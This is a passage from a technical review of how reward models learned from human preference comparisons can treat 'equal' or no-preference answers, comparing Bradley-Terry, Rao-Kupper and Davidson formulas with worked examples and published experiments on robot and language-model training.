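| 0 | 46% | 46% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 43% | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 22% | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.39 |

Chen and colleagues derive the same slopes for language models and also find that Rao and Kupper's formula pulls the two scores together more strongly. The stronger pull helps when the reward model has overestimated a gap, but hurts when a tired rater presses "equal" on a clear pair. Such mistakes have less effect under Davidson's formula, because it allows for some ties even at a gap of 4.

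A designer can test which formula suits the raters by showing the same pairs with and without an "equal" button. Suppose that without the button, raters pick the better clip 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2. With the button, Davidson's formula predicts that 88% of the answers that pick a clip will still favour the better one. Rao and Kupper's formula with δ = 1 predicts 94%, because raters use "equal" in many of the cases where they would have been wrong.

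### One set of answers, different return gaps

Suppose 100 people compare the same two clips of a walking robot. Fifty choose the first, ten choose the second and forty say "equal". Each treatment gives a best-fitting return gap:

| Treatment | Fitted gap | How it fits the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half label | 0.85 | Splits the ties evenly, making 70 answers for the first clip and 30 for the second |
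| Rao-Kupper | 1.10 | Matches all three shares, with θ = 3 |
| Davidson | 1.61 | Matches all three shares, with ν = 1.79 |
| Leave out | 1.61 | Uses only the 50 choices of the first clip and the 10 of the second |

With a single pair, Davidson's formula gives the same gap as leaving the ties out, because ν alone can account for all forty ties. The ties affect the gaps only when many pairs share the same ν. In that case, a pair with more ties than usual must have a smaller gap.

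Firth and colleagues describe a case in which the ranking doesn't depend on ν. If raters compare every pair of items equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items by points, with two for a win and one for a tie. Half labels give the same ranking here, so the two treatments differ only in the size of the gaps between scores. But raters training a robot usually see each clip once or a few times, and the reward model has to generalise to clips they never saw, so the choice of treatment can affect the ranking too.

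### Estimating the indifference threshold

The most direct way to estimate δ is to show raters pairs of equal value and count the "equal" answers. If t is the share of "equal" answers on these pairs, then

δ = ln( (1 + t) / (1 − t) )

A share of 46% gives a threshold δ of 1.0. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for δ is about 0.76 to 1.26, which is probably precise enough for a starting value. Like the planted checks described earlier, these clips should look different but be equally good.

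Chen and colleagues skip this measurement and assume that equally good items tie half the time, which makes θ equal to 3 and δ equal to 1.10. A designer with real raters can easily check this assumption.

The program can also learn the threshold along with the reward. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a way to rank language models that counts the wins and ties for each pair of models, then fits the strengths and the tie parameter together to maximize the likelihood of those counts. For a reward model, the designer can add one trainable number, η, and set the threshold to δ = e^η, which keeps it positive.

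The loss must include the factor θ² − 1 from the formula for "equal", even though it doesn't affect the gradient with respect to the returns. Without this factor, lowering the threshold δ reduces the loss for every answer, so training drives δ to zero. With Davidson's formula, a simple check on the fitted ν is that the expected number of ties should equal the number that raters gave.

When a clip wins every comparison, the fit can keep raising its return without limit. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trains a language model on the results of tournaments between arguments, uses Rao and Kupper's formula with a penalty that keeps the arguments' strengths near a neutral value. The same penalty is useful for clips, but if it shrinks the returns a lot, the fitted threshold will shrink too.

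Another option is to try several values of θ on held-out data, although the best-performing value may not match how the raters behave. Liu and colleagues tried 2, 5 and 10 as part of a correction for data without ties, and got the highest accuracy at 5. They then used 5 for data with ties. A θ of 5 implies that equally good answers tie 67% of the time, but they did not check this rate against their labels.

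Copying parameter values from papers is risky because papers define ν differently. Chen and colleagues write 2ν where the formula above has ν, so their ν = 1 is ν = 2 here, and equal items tie half the time. *Consistency Is Not Validity* uses ν for Rao and Kupper's parameter, where a value of 1 would rule out ties.

A threshold δ also applies only to the scale of returns on which it was estimated. If the program halves every reward, it must halve δ as well. Longer clips need a new estimate because the return gaps and the difficulty of judging them change.

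### Different thresholds for different raters

Suppose a rater with a threshold of 0.5 answers "equal" on 24% of pairs with a return gap of 0 and 11% of pairs with a gap of 2, while a rater with a threshold of 2 answers "equal" on 76% and 48% of those pairs, respectively. The first rater's "equal" is stronger evidence that the clips are equally good, because it is 2.3 times as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 2, compared with 1.6 times for the second rater. A model fitted with a single threshold for all raters ignores this difference.

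Liu and colleagues, for example, used two language models, Llama and Qwen, as labellers and asked both the same question about whether pairs of chatbot responses were equally good. In a dataset of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as ties and Qwen marked 3,553, about four times as many.

Bıyık and colleagues show how to learn a threshold, δ, for each person. Their program keeps a set of candidate combinations of reward weights and δ, and uses each answer to update how plausible each combination is. They tested this on 100 simulated users with thresholds between 0 and 2. The program learned the users' preferences best when it was given their thresholds, but even without them it did better than with forced choices. The simulated users followed the formula exactly, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for people whose threshold drifts as they get tired.

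Fifty answers from one rater may include only a handful of ties, too few to estimate that rater's threshold reliably. The designer can start each rater's estimate at the group average and move it away only as that rater's answers accumulate.

The threshold may also vary between pairs. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) finds that a single tie parameter cannot capture how often different pairs of chatbots tie, and replaces it with one for each pair. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) makes the parameter depend on the user's prompt. For clips, a poor camera angle or mismatched starting positions could raise the threshold for a pair.

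However, too much flexibility makes the ties useless. If Davidson's formula has a separate ν for every pair, the fit gives the same returns as it would without the ties, as the 100 answers about the walking robot show. It is safer to let the threshold depend on the rater, the camera and the clip length, but not on the robot's behaviour.

### Matching the treatment to the reason

A half label is right for a true tie, such as the mug on either side of the shelf. A rater seeing no difference is weaker evidence of a tie, since raters also miss real differences. The designer can give such an answer less weight, for example a fifth as much with a label of (0.1, 0.1). Rao and Kupper's formula handles small differences that raters sometimes miss, but it doesn't help with a difference that the video never shows. If the recorded data show that one robot pressed much harder on the table, the program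 should leave the pair out.

A half label is wrong for an incomparable pair, because a single return per clip can't represent a conflict between criteria. Rao and Kupper's formula can hide this problem. The rater described earlier prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either. With a large enough threshold, the formula fits these answers well by placing B between A and A+, as Luce's semiorder does, even though the rater hasn't placed B anywhere on that scale. The inflated threshold also weakens the evidence from genuine ties. Incomparable pairs belong in a separate dataset, where the designer can use them to estimate how raters weigh the criteria.

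Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" answer needs its own treatment. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* adds an imaginary bad chatbot with a score of zero and makes "both are bad" more likely when both real chatbots have low scores, so the scores reflect absolute quality. A similar option for clips could help set the zero point of the reward, which the Bradley-Terry formula leaves arbitrary.

The table shows how to treat each answer on the sample form, and the plain buttons that many labelling efforts use instead. To compare the two formulas, a designer should test both on the same held-out choices, because their loss values are on different scales.

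| Rater's answer | With the Bradley-Terry formula | With the Rao-Kupper formula |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a clip | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | Use the probability of that choice |
| "I can see differences, but the clips are equally good" | Half label | Use the probability of "equal" |
| "I can't see any difference" | Half label with a reduced weight, or leave out if the recording shows a hidden difference | Use the probability of "equal", or leave out if the recording shows a hidden difference |
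| "Each clip is better in a different way" | Leave out, and keep for a model with separate scores | Leave out, and keep for a model with separate scores |
| "I couldn't see or follow what happened" | Leave out, fix the clip and show it again | Leave out, fix the clip and show it again |
| "Equal", with no reason | Half label, with a reduced weight for raters who use it often | Use the probability of "equal", with a threshold for each rater |
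| "Cannot tell" or "skip", with no reason | Leave out, and ask for reasons on a sample | Leave out, and ask for reasons on a sample |

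## How omitted or discarded no-preference answers change the learned reward

Many labelling projects either don't offer a no-preference option or discard the no-preference answers. A calculation with a known true gap shows how each practice changes the learned reward.

### Dropping and splitting ties when the true gap is known

Suppose one clip's true reward is 2 higher than another's, and enough raters judge the pair that chance doesn't affect the totals. A program fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to their answers, and either drops the "equal" answers or counts each one as half a vote for each clip.

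The result depends on how raters use "equal". In the table, some raters follow Rao and Kupper's formula with an indifference threshold of δ = 1, and others follow Davidson's formula with ν = 1.72. Both groups answer "equal" 46% of the time when two clips are equally good.

| True gap | Raters follow | Better clip | Worse clip | "Equal" | Gap if ties are dropped | Gap if ties are split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
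| 2 | Rao-Kupper | 73% | 5% | 22% | 2.74 | 1.67 |
| 2 | Davidson | 57% | 8% | 36% | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | Rao-Kupper | 38% | 18% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | Davidson | 34% | 21% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Suppose 100 raters compare two clips with a reward gap of 2. Without an "equal" button, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 88 pick the better clip and 12 the worse. With the button, Rao and Kupper's formula predicts that 22 raters switch to "equal", 15 from the better clip and 7 from the worse. The better clip loses 17% of its votes and the worse clip loses 60%. Dropping the ties therefore leaves a more lopsided vote than the one without the button, and the fitted gap is too wide.

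Under Davidson's formula, 36% of the raters who would otherwise have chosen each clip answer "equal" instead. The odds between the clips stay at 7.4 to 1, so dropping the ties does not bias the learned reward.

Splitting the ties narrows the gap under both formulas, because it adds the same number of answers to each side. The Rao-Kupper vote becomes 84 to 16, and the Davidson vote becomes 74 to 26.

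More cautious raters make the errors larger. Liu and colleagues used a θ of 5 for language models, which corresponds to a δ of 1.61. At that value, the program learns a true reward gap of 2 as 3.12 if it drops the ties and as 1.30 if it splits them.

A designer who switches to Rao and Kupper's formula also has to keep the ties. If the program drops the "equal" answers and fits only the choices with that formula, the fitted gap at δ = 1 rises to 3.68, worse than the 2.74 from the plain Bradley-Terry model. Under this formula each choice widens the gap, and no ties remain to narrow it.

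### When a wrong scale matters

If every gap changed by the same factor, most robots would behave the same, since doubling all rewards doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. Splitting Davidson raters' ties multiplies the gaps by nearly the same factor, 0.535 for the gap of 2 and 0.538 for the gap of 0.5.

Even a uniform change in the scale of the reward matters when training combines the reward with another term. Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shrinking all rewards to 54% of their true size has the same effect as making that penalty 1.9 times as heavy, so the model changes less than the raters' answers warrant. The soft actor-critic algorithm, which many of the robot experiments use, similarly adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward.

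With Rao-Kupper raters, the distortion varies with the size of the gap. Dropping ties multiplies the small gap by 1.45 and the large one by 1.37. Splitting them multiplies the small gap by 0.79 and the large one by 0.84.

Suppose a robot's route has one doorway and four stretches of corridor. Gait X is better by 2 in the doorway, and gait Y is better by 0.5 in each stretch of corridor, so the gaits are equally good overall. Raters compare doorway clips only with doorway clips and corridor clips with corridor clips, so the reward model can fit each gap exactly. Under the learned reward, gait Y wins by 2.91 to 2.74 if the program drops the ties, but gait X wins by 1.67 to 1.58 if it splits them.

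These margins are small, so they would change the robot's gait only when the two gaits were already close. The margins grow when the advantages are more unequal in size. If gait X is better by 4 in the doorway and gait Y is better by 0.5 in each of eight stretches, dropping the ties gives gait Y a total learned advantage of 5.82, against 4.96 for gait X.

### What nobody measures after the ties are gone

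The calculation assumes that at least some raters choose a clip in every pair. If one clip shows the mug on the left of the shelf and the other shows it on the right, every rater may answer "equal". Dropping those answers leaves no data that directly compares the two sides.

The reward model still gives each side a value because it generalises from other pairs. If the robot happened to use the left side in clips where it also moved gently, the model may assign some of the value of gentleness to the left side. The robot then uses the left side even when that takes extra effort. An "equal" answer on two clips that differ only in the side would correct this mistake, but the program discarded such answers.

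Omitting no-preference answers can likewise remove every comparison between two groups of clips. Suppose raters compare kitchen clips with hallway clips and call every such pair equal. The remaining answers can be used to rank clips within each room, but not across rooms.

### When raters have to choose

If raters must pick one clip, they cannot record ties. The effect on the learned reward then depends on how they choose between clips they would have called equal.

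In the Rao-Kupper example, 22 raters would have answered "equal" at a gap of 2. If they instead follow a faint leaning, 15 pick the better clip and 7 the worse, and the fitted gap is exactly 2.00, which is more accurate than dropping or splitting the ties. If they guess at random, 11 pick each clip and the fitted gap is 1.67, the same as with half labels. Liu and colleagues assume random guessing in their derivation, so they overestimate the bias for raters whose guesses are better than chance.

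Coin tosses are also noisier than half labels. A designer needs 1.7 times as many forced answers to estimate a true gap of 2 with the same precision, and 1.8 times as many for a gap of 0.5. The extra noise matters most when the program sees each pair only once. If the program already correctly predicts equal returns for a pair, a half label doesn't change the prediction, but a coin toss pushes the two returns apart in a random direction.

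If raters break ties using a visible but irrelevant feature, the learned reward will favour that feature. Suppose they settle every tie by picking the clip in which the household robot uses its right arm. When only one clip shows the right arm, the fitted gap is the true gap plus δ if that clip is the better one, and minus δ if it is the worse one. With a δ of 1, the reward model learns the true returns plus a bonus of 1 for using the right arm. The robot will then use its right arm even when its left would do better by 0.9. Collecting more answers makes the estimate of this bonus more precise but does not remove it.

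The effect is smaller if raters follow the habit less consistently. If they favour the feature in 80% of their ties and go against it in the rest, the bonus on equally good clips is 0.57. Raters are likely to have some habits of this kind, because most people in Slovic's experiment with gift packages chose between equally valued packages by the component they considered more important.

Always pressing "left" does less harm, provided the software assigns the sides at random. The reward model scores each clip without using its position, so over many pairs the habit has the same average effect as a coin toss. But if the software always puts the newer clip on the left, the model learns a bonus for whatever the agent has recently started doing, and the agent does more of it whether or not it is an improvement.

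### Scripted raters that err, skip or answer "equal"

Lee and colleagues built a set of scripted teachers to find out how much different imperfections matter. Each one departs from a perfect teacher in a single way:

- **Stoc** chooses at random with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry formula, so its errors fall mostly on close pairs.
- **Mistake** gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the pair is.
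- **Equal** gives a half label when the return gap is small.
- **Skip** drops the pair when both returns are low.
- **Myopic** gives more weight to the end of each clip.

The experiments tested the teachers on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, using two training methods with ten runs of each. Both methods did fairly well with the Equal, Skip and perfect teachers, and often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, the harder of the two walking tasks, answers from Equal and Skip were more useful than perfect answers.

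Half labels may work better than correct choices because they show that some gaps in reward are small. A perfect teacher gives the same label whether one clip is better by 0.01 or by 30, so its labels record only which clip is better. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these labels then tends to widen both gaps. This explanation fits the result for Equal, although Lee and colleagues did not test it.

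Another of their experiments also suggests that half labels are useful. They gave the Equal teacher 2,000 pairs of clips of the four-legged robot, selected by several rules. The rules that selected uncertain pairs produced more half labels than the others, yet the agents trained on those labels performed better. Judging the rules by the number of clear choices would therefore have meant rejecting the best ones.

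Allowing for error in general was less useful. Lee and colleagues replaced the labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), much as Christiano and colleagues had allowed for random answers. The change brought only marginal gains with the Mistake teacher and 500 pairs of clips of the two-legged robot.

The result for Skip has little to do with ties. Its threshold is a tenth of what the current agent earns on average in a clip, and a pair is dropped only if both clips fall below it. In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues use a teacher that drops pairs with a small gap. They call the width of the band the "skip rate", although it is a multiple of the average return of a clip and not the share of pairs skipped. If the average clip earns 20, the teachers respond as follows:

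| Returns of the two clips | B-Pref, Skip | B-Pref, Equal | CLARIFY, skip rate 0.5 | CLARIFY, skip rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | Drop | Half label | Drop | Drop |
| 19 and 20 | Choose | Half label | Drop | Drop |
| 15 and 24 | Choose | Choose | Drop | Drop |
| 8 and 20 | Choose | Choose | Choose | Drop |

The second row is a near-tie between two good clips, and B-Pref's Skip teacher answers it correctly. Its success suggests that training can do without answers about two worthless clips, but it doesn't show that a program can safely discard "equal" answers about two good ones.

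### "About Equal" in simulation

Bıyık and colleagues compared forced choice to a format that also offered "About Equal" in their four simulated tasks, with users who followed Rao and Kupper's formula. With the extra answer, users made fewer wrong choices in every task, and the program learned the weights faster.

Part of this result follows from the formula. At a true gap of 0.5, a user who must choose picks the worse clip 38% of the time and the better clip 62% of the time. When the user can answer "About Equal", those figures fall to 18% and 38%. Among the choices users still make, the share that are correct rises only from 62% to 67%, so most of the drop in wrong answers comes from users choosing less often.

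Faster learning is therefore the more interesting finding, and Bıyık and colleagues ran a further experiment to investigate its cause. They compared a program that learned from simulated users' "About Equal" answers with one that ignored those answers and removed the pairs so as not to ask about them again. Learning from the answers gave better results for driving, tossing an object and reaching with a robot arm, but made very little difference in the fourth task, a simple mathematical system.

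This experiment isolates the harm from discarding ties more cleanly than the others with simulated raters, because the form, the users and the learning program stay the same. Two features limit what it shows about ordinary reward models. First, the users answered by the same formula that the program used to interpret them, so the program gave each "About Equal" answer exactly the right weight. Second, Bıyık and colleagues measured success by whether the learned weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones, ignoring their overall size, so a program that made every gap in reward 40% too wide could still get a perfect score.

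### Guessing on near-ties

In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues use a teacher that must always choose, and that guesses when the two clips come from runs with similar total returns. They tried counting returns as similar when they differed by less than 10%, 20% or 30% of the recent average return.

At 30%, the teacher guessed on 76% of the pairs selected by disagreement for the two-legged running robot. If half of those guesses were wrong, 38% of all labels were wrong. With S-EPOA's own choice of pairs, the figure falls to 27%. S-EPOA did better than its competitors in most of the walking and running tasks, while several of the other methods were unstable or failed.

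More answers helped less than one might expect. With the same 30% teacher, Mu and colleagues compared S-EPOA with SURF, an earlier method that chooses pairs by disagreement:

| Number of pairs | S-EPOA, average return | SURF, average return |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 444 | 404 |
| 1,000 | 464 | 438 |
| 2,000 | 507 | 488 |
| 10,000 | 569 | 468 |

SURF did not improve beyond 2,000 pairs, even with five times as many answers. S-EPOA's last figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 197. SURF could have stopped improving because the teacher guessed or because of a limit in the training method. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include a teacher that never guesses.

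Filtering out bad labels afterwards is unlikely to solve the problem. RIME, a competitor of S-EPOA, flags answers with unusually high loss. That works for a wrong answer on an obvious pair, but a guess on a near-tie has a normal loss whichever clip the rater picks. If the reward model predicts a gap of 0.1, the loss is 0.64 for the expected answer and 0.74 for the unexpected one.

The S-EPOA teacher also guesses on some pairs that a person would find easy. Suppose the robot stumbles once in each of two runs, early in one and late in the other. The runs earn about the same reward, so the teacher guesses, even if one clip shows a stumble and the other shows steady running. This makes the test harsher than forcing real raters to choose.

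Mu and colleagues did not test labelling each clip in the same near-ties 0.5, or dropping those pairs. Their experiments therefore show that S-EPOA performs better than other methods when a teacher guesses, but not how much of the damage a no-preference option would prevent.

### Skipping near-ties

When two clips are nearly tied, CLARIFY's teacher skips the pair instead of guessing. Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY with this teacher at skip rates of 0.5 and 0.7 on nine tasks, with six runs each. The table shows their results averaged over the seven robot-arm tasks.

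| Method | Success at skip rate 0.5 | Success at skip rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| CLARIFY | 58% | 55% |
| OPRL | 46% | 40% |
| LiRE | 37% | 33% |
| Preference Transformer | 34% | 29% |
| MR | 25% | 23% |
| OPPO | 6% | 5% |

Agents trained on the programmed reward succeeded 87% of the time. All six methods did slightly worse overall when the teacher skipped more, though results fell on some tasks and rose on others. CLARIFY's success rate fell from 29% to 18% at closing a box and rose from 77.5% to 79.4% at turning a dial. The two tasks with simulated bodies showed no consistent pattern either.

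Mu and colleagues conclude that skipping degrades the plain reward model, MR. Their comparison of the two skip rates supports this only weakly, and they report no runs in which the teacher answered every pair. The gap between MR and the agents trained on the true reward could therefore come from the skipped pairs, the small number of answers or the reward model itself.

These results also can't show the distortion calculated at the start of this section. A Rao-Kupper rater shown the same pair repeatedly will sometimes answer "equal" and sometimes choose a clip, and dropping the ties changes the share of the remaining choices that each clip gets. CLARIFY's teacher always treats the same pair the same way and is always right when it answers, so dropping its skips loses information about close pairs but doesn't change the other answers.

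One advantage of CLARIFY over methods such as OPRL and MR is that it trains its map of clips on the skipped pairs those methods discard. Adding these pairs to the map's training raised success on the dial task from 71% to 78%, about the same gain as on the sweeping task described earlier. With six runs each, as in the main experiments, the two gains are 1.6 and 2.4 times their standard errors.

Skipped pairs seem to contain useful information, but CLARIFY uses it only to choose better questions and doesn't train the reward model on it. LiRE does give half labels to close pairs, but it also arranges clips in ranked lists, so comparing it with OPRL or CLARIFY doesn't isolate the effect of the half labels.

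### Ties in training language models

Preference datasets for language models are much larger. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with one that Anthropic published in 2022, in which raters had to choose one of two responses. In one pair, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. Across ten reward models trained on the whole dataset, the average difference between the two responses' scores was 0.003.

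Liu and colleagues then had language models label some pairs as ties, and found that training with Rao and Kupper's formula consistently beat training with the Bradley-Terry model. The ties may not explain the improvement, because they made up at most 2% of the pairs, while the formula also changes the loss for every ordinary choice. It shifts the Bradley-Terry curve, so that with a θ of 5 the preferred response needs an extra reward lead of 1.61 to get the same probability. Developers sometimes add such a margin on purpose. A fair test would compare the tie-aware formula with a plain margin of the same size, and then add the ties. Liu and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of ties labelled by people.

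Chen and colleagues added tied pairs to the training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They tested this on two translation tasks and one task of summarising posts. For translation, a program generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The translations with the highest and lowest scores made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. For Chinese to English, this produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

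Chen and colleagues found that adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations and summaries worse. In every tied pair, they labelled the version with the slightly higher score as the winner, so their experiment tested forced choices on near-ties and isn't evidence against half labels.

The mathematics of DPO shows why such labels can do harm. If raters prefer one answer with probability γ, ideal training multiplies the starting model's odds between the two answers by

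(γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. At γ = 0.5 the factor is 1, so a true tie leaves the odds alone. At γ = 0.6 and a β of 0.1, the factor is already 58. A label that names a winner on a near-tie, seen only once, pushes the odds further still.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas, and marked the close pairs as ties. The loss of quality disappeared. The ties also kept the trained model closer to the starting model, as expected from the factor of 1. Ties were therefore harmless in these tasks and useful for restraining the model, but Chen and colleagues did not show that they improve its translations.

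The closest thing to a test of discarding people's answers uses a dataset of people's choices between two summaries. Chen and colleagues identified about 14,000 pairs (15%) that a trained model scored as nearly equal. Leaving those pairs out gave better summaries than keeping the forced choices. However, the selection relied on the model's scores, and nobody had asked the raters whether they had a preference.

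In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same close pairs were harmful under one loss but not under another. This fits the claim in the title of the more recent *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) that such pairs are useful with the right training.

### What the tests with people compared

None of these experiments compared the rewards learned when people judged the same clips with and without a no-preference option. Mu and colleagues required raters to choose in *S-EPOA* and let them skip in *CLARIFY*, but the clips and tasks differed, and both studies were about which pairs to show.

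Simulations by Bıyık and colleagues favoured adding an "About Equal" answer, but their user study used forced choice only, so it provides no evidence on whether the extra answer helps people.

After each choice, participants also said whether they could tell the two clips apart. Bıyık and colleagues used these answers only to count how many indistinguishable pairs each selection rule produced, but a researcher could also use them to fit the weights three times: with every choice, without the choices between clips that looked the same, and with those choices replaced by half labels. Comparing the fits would show how discarding those choices changes the weights. It would not show whether people choose differently on the other pairs when they have a no-preference button.
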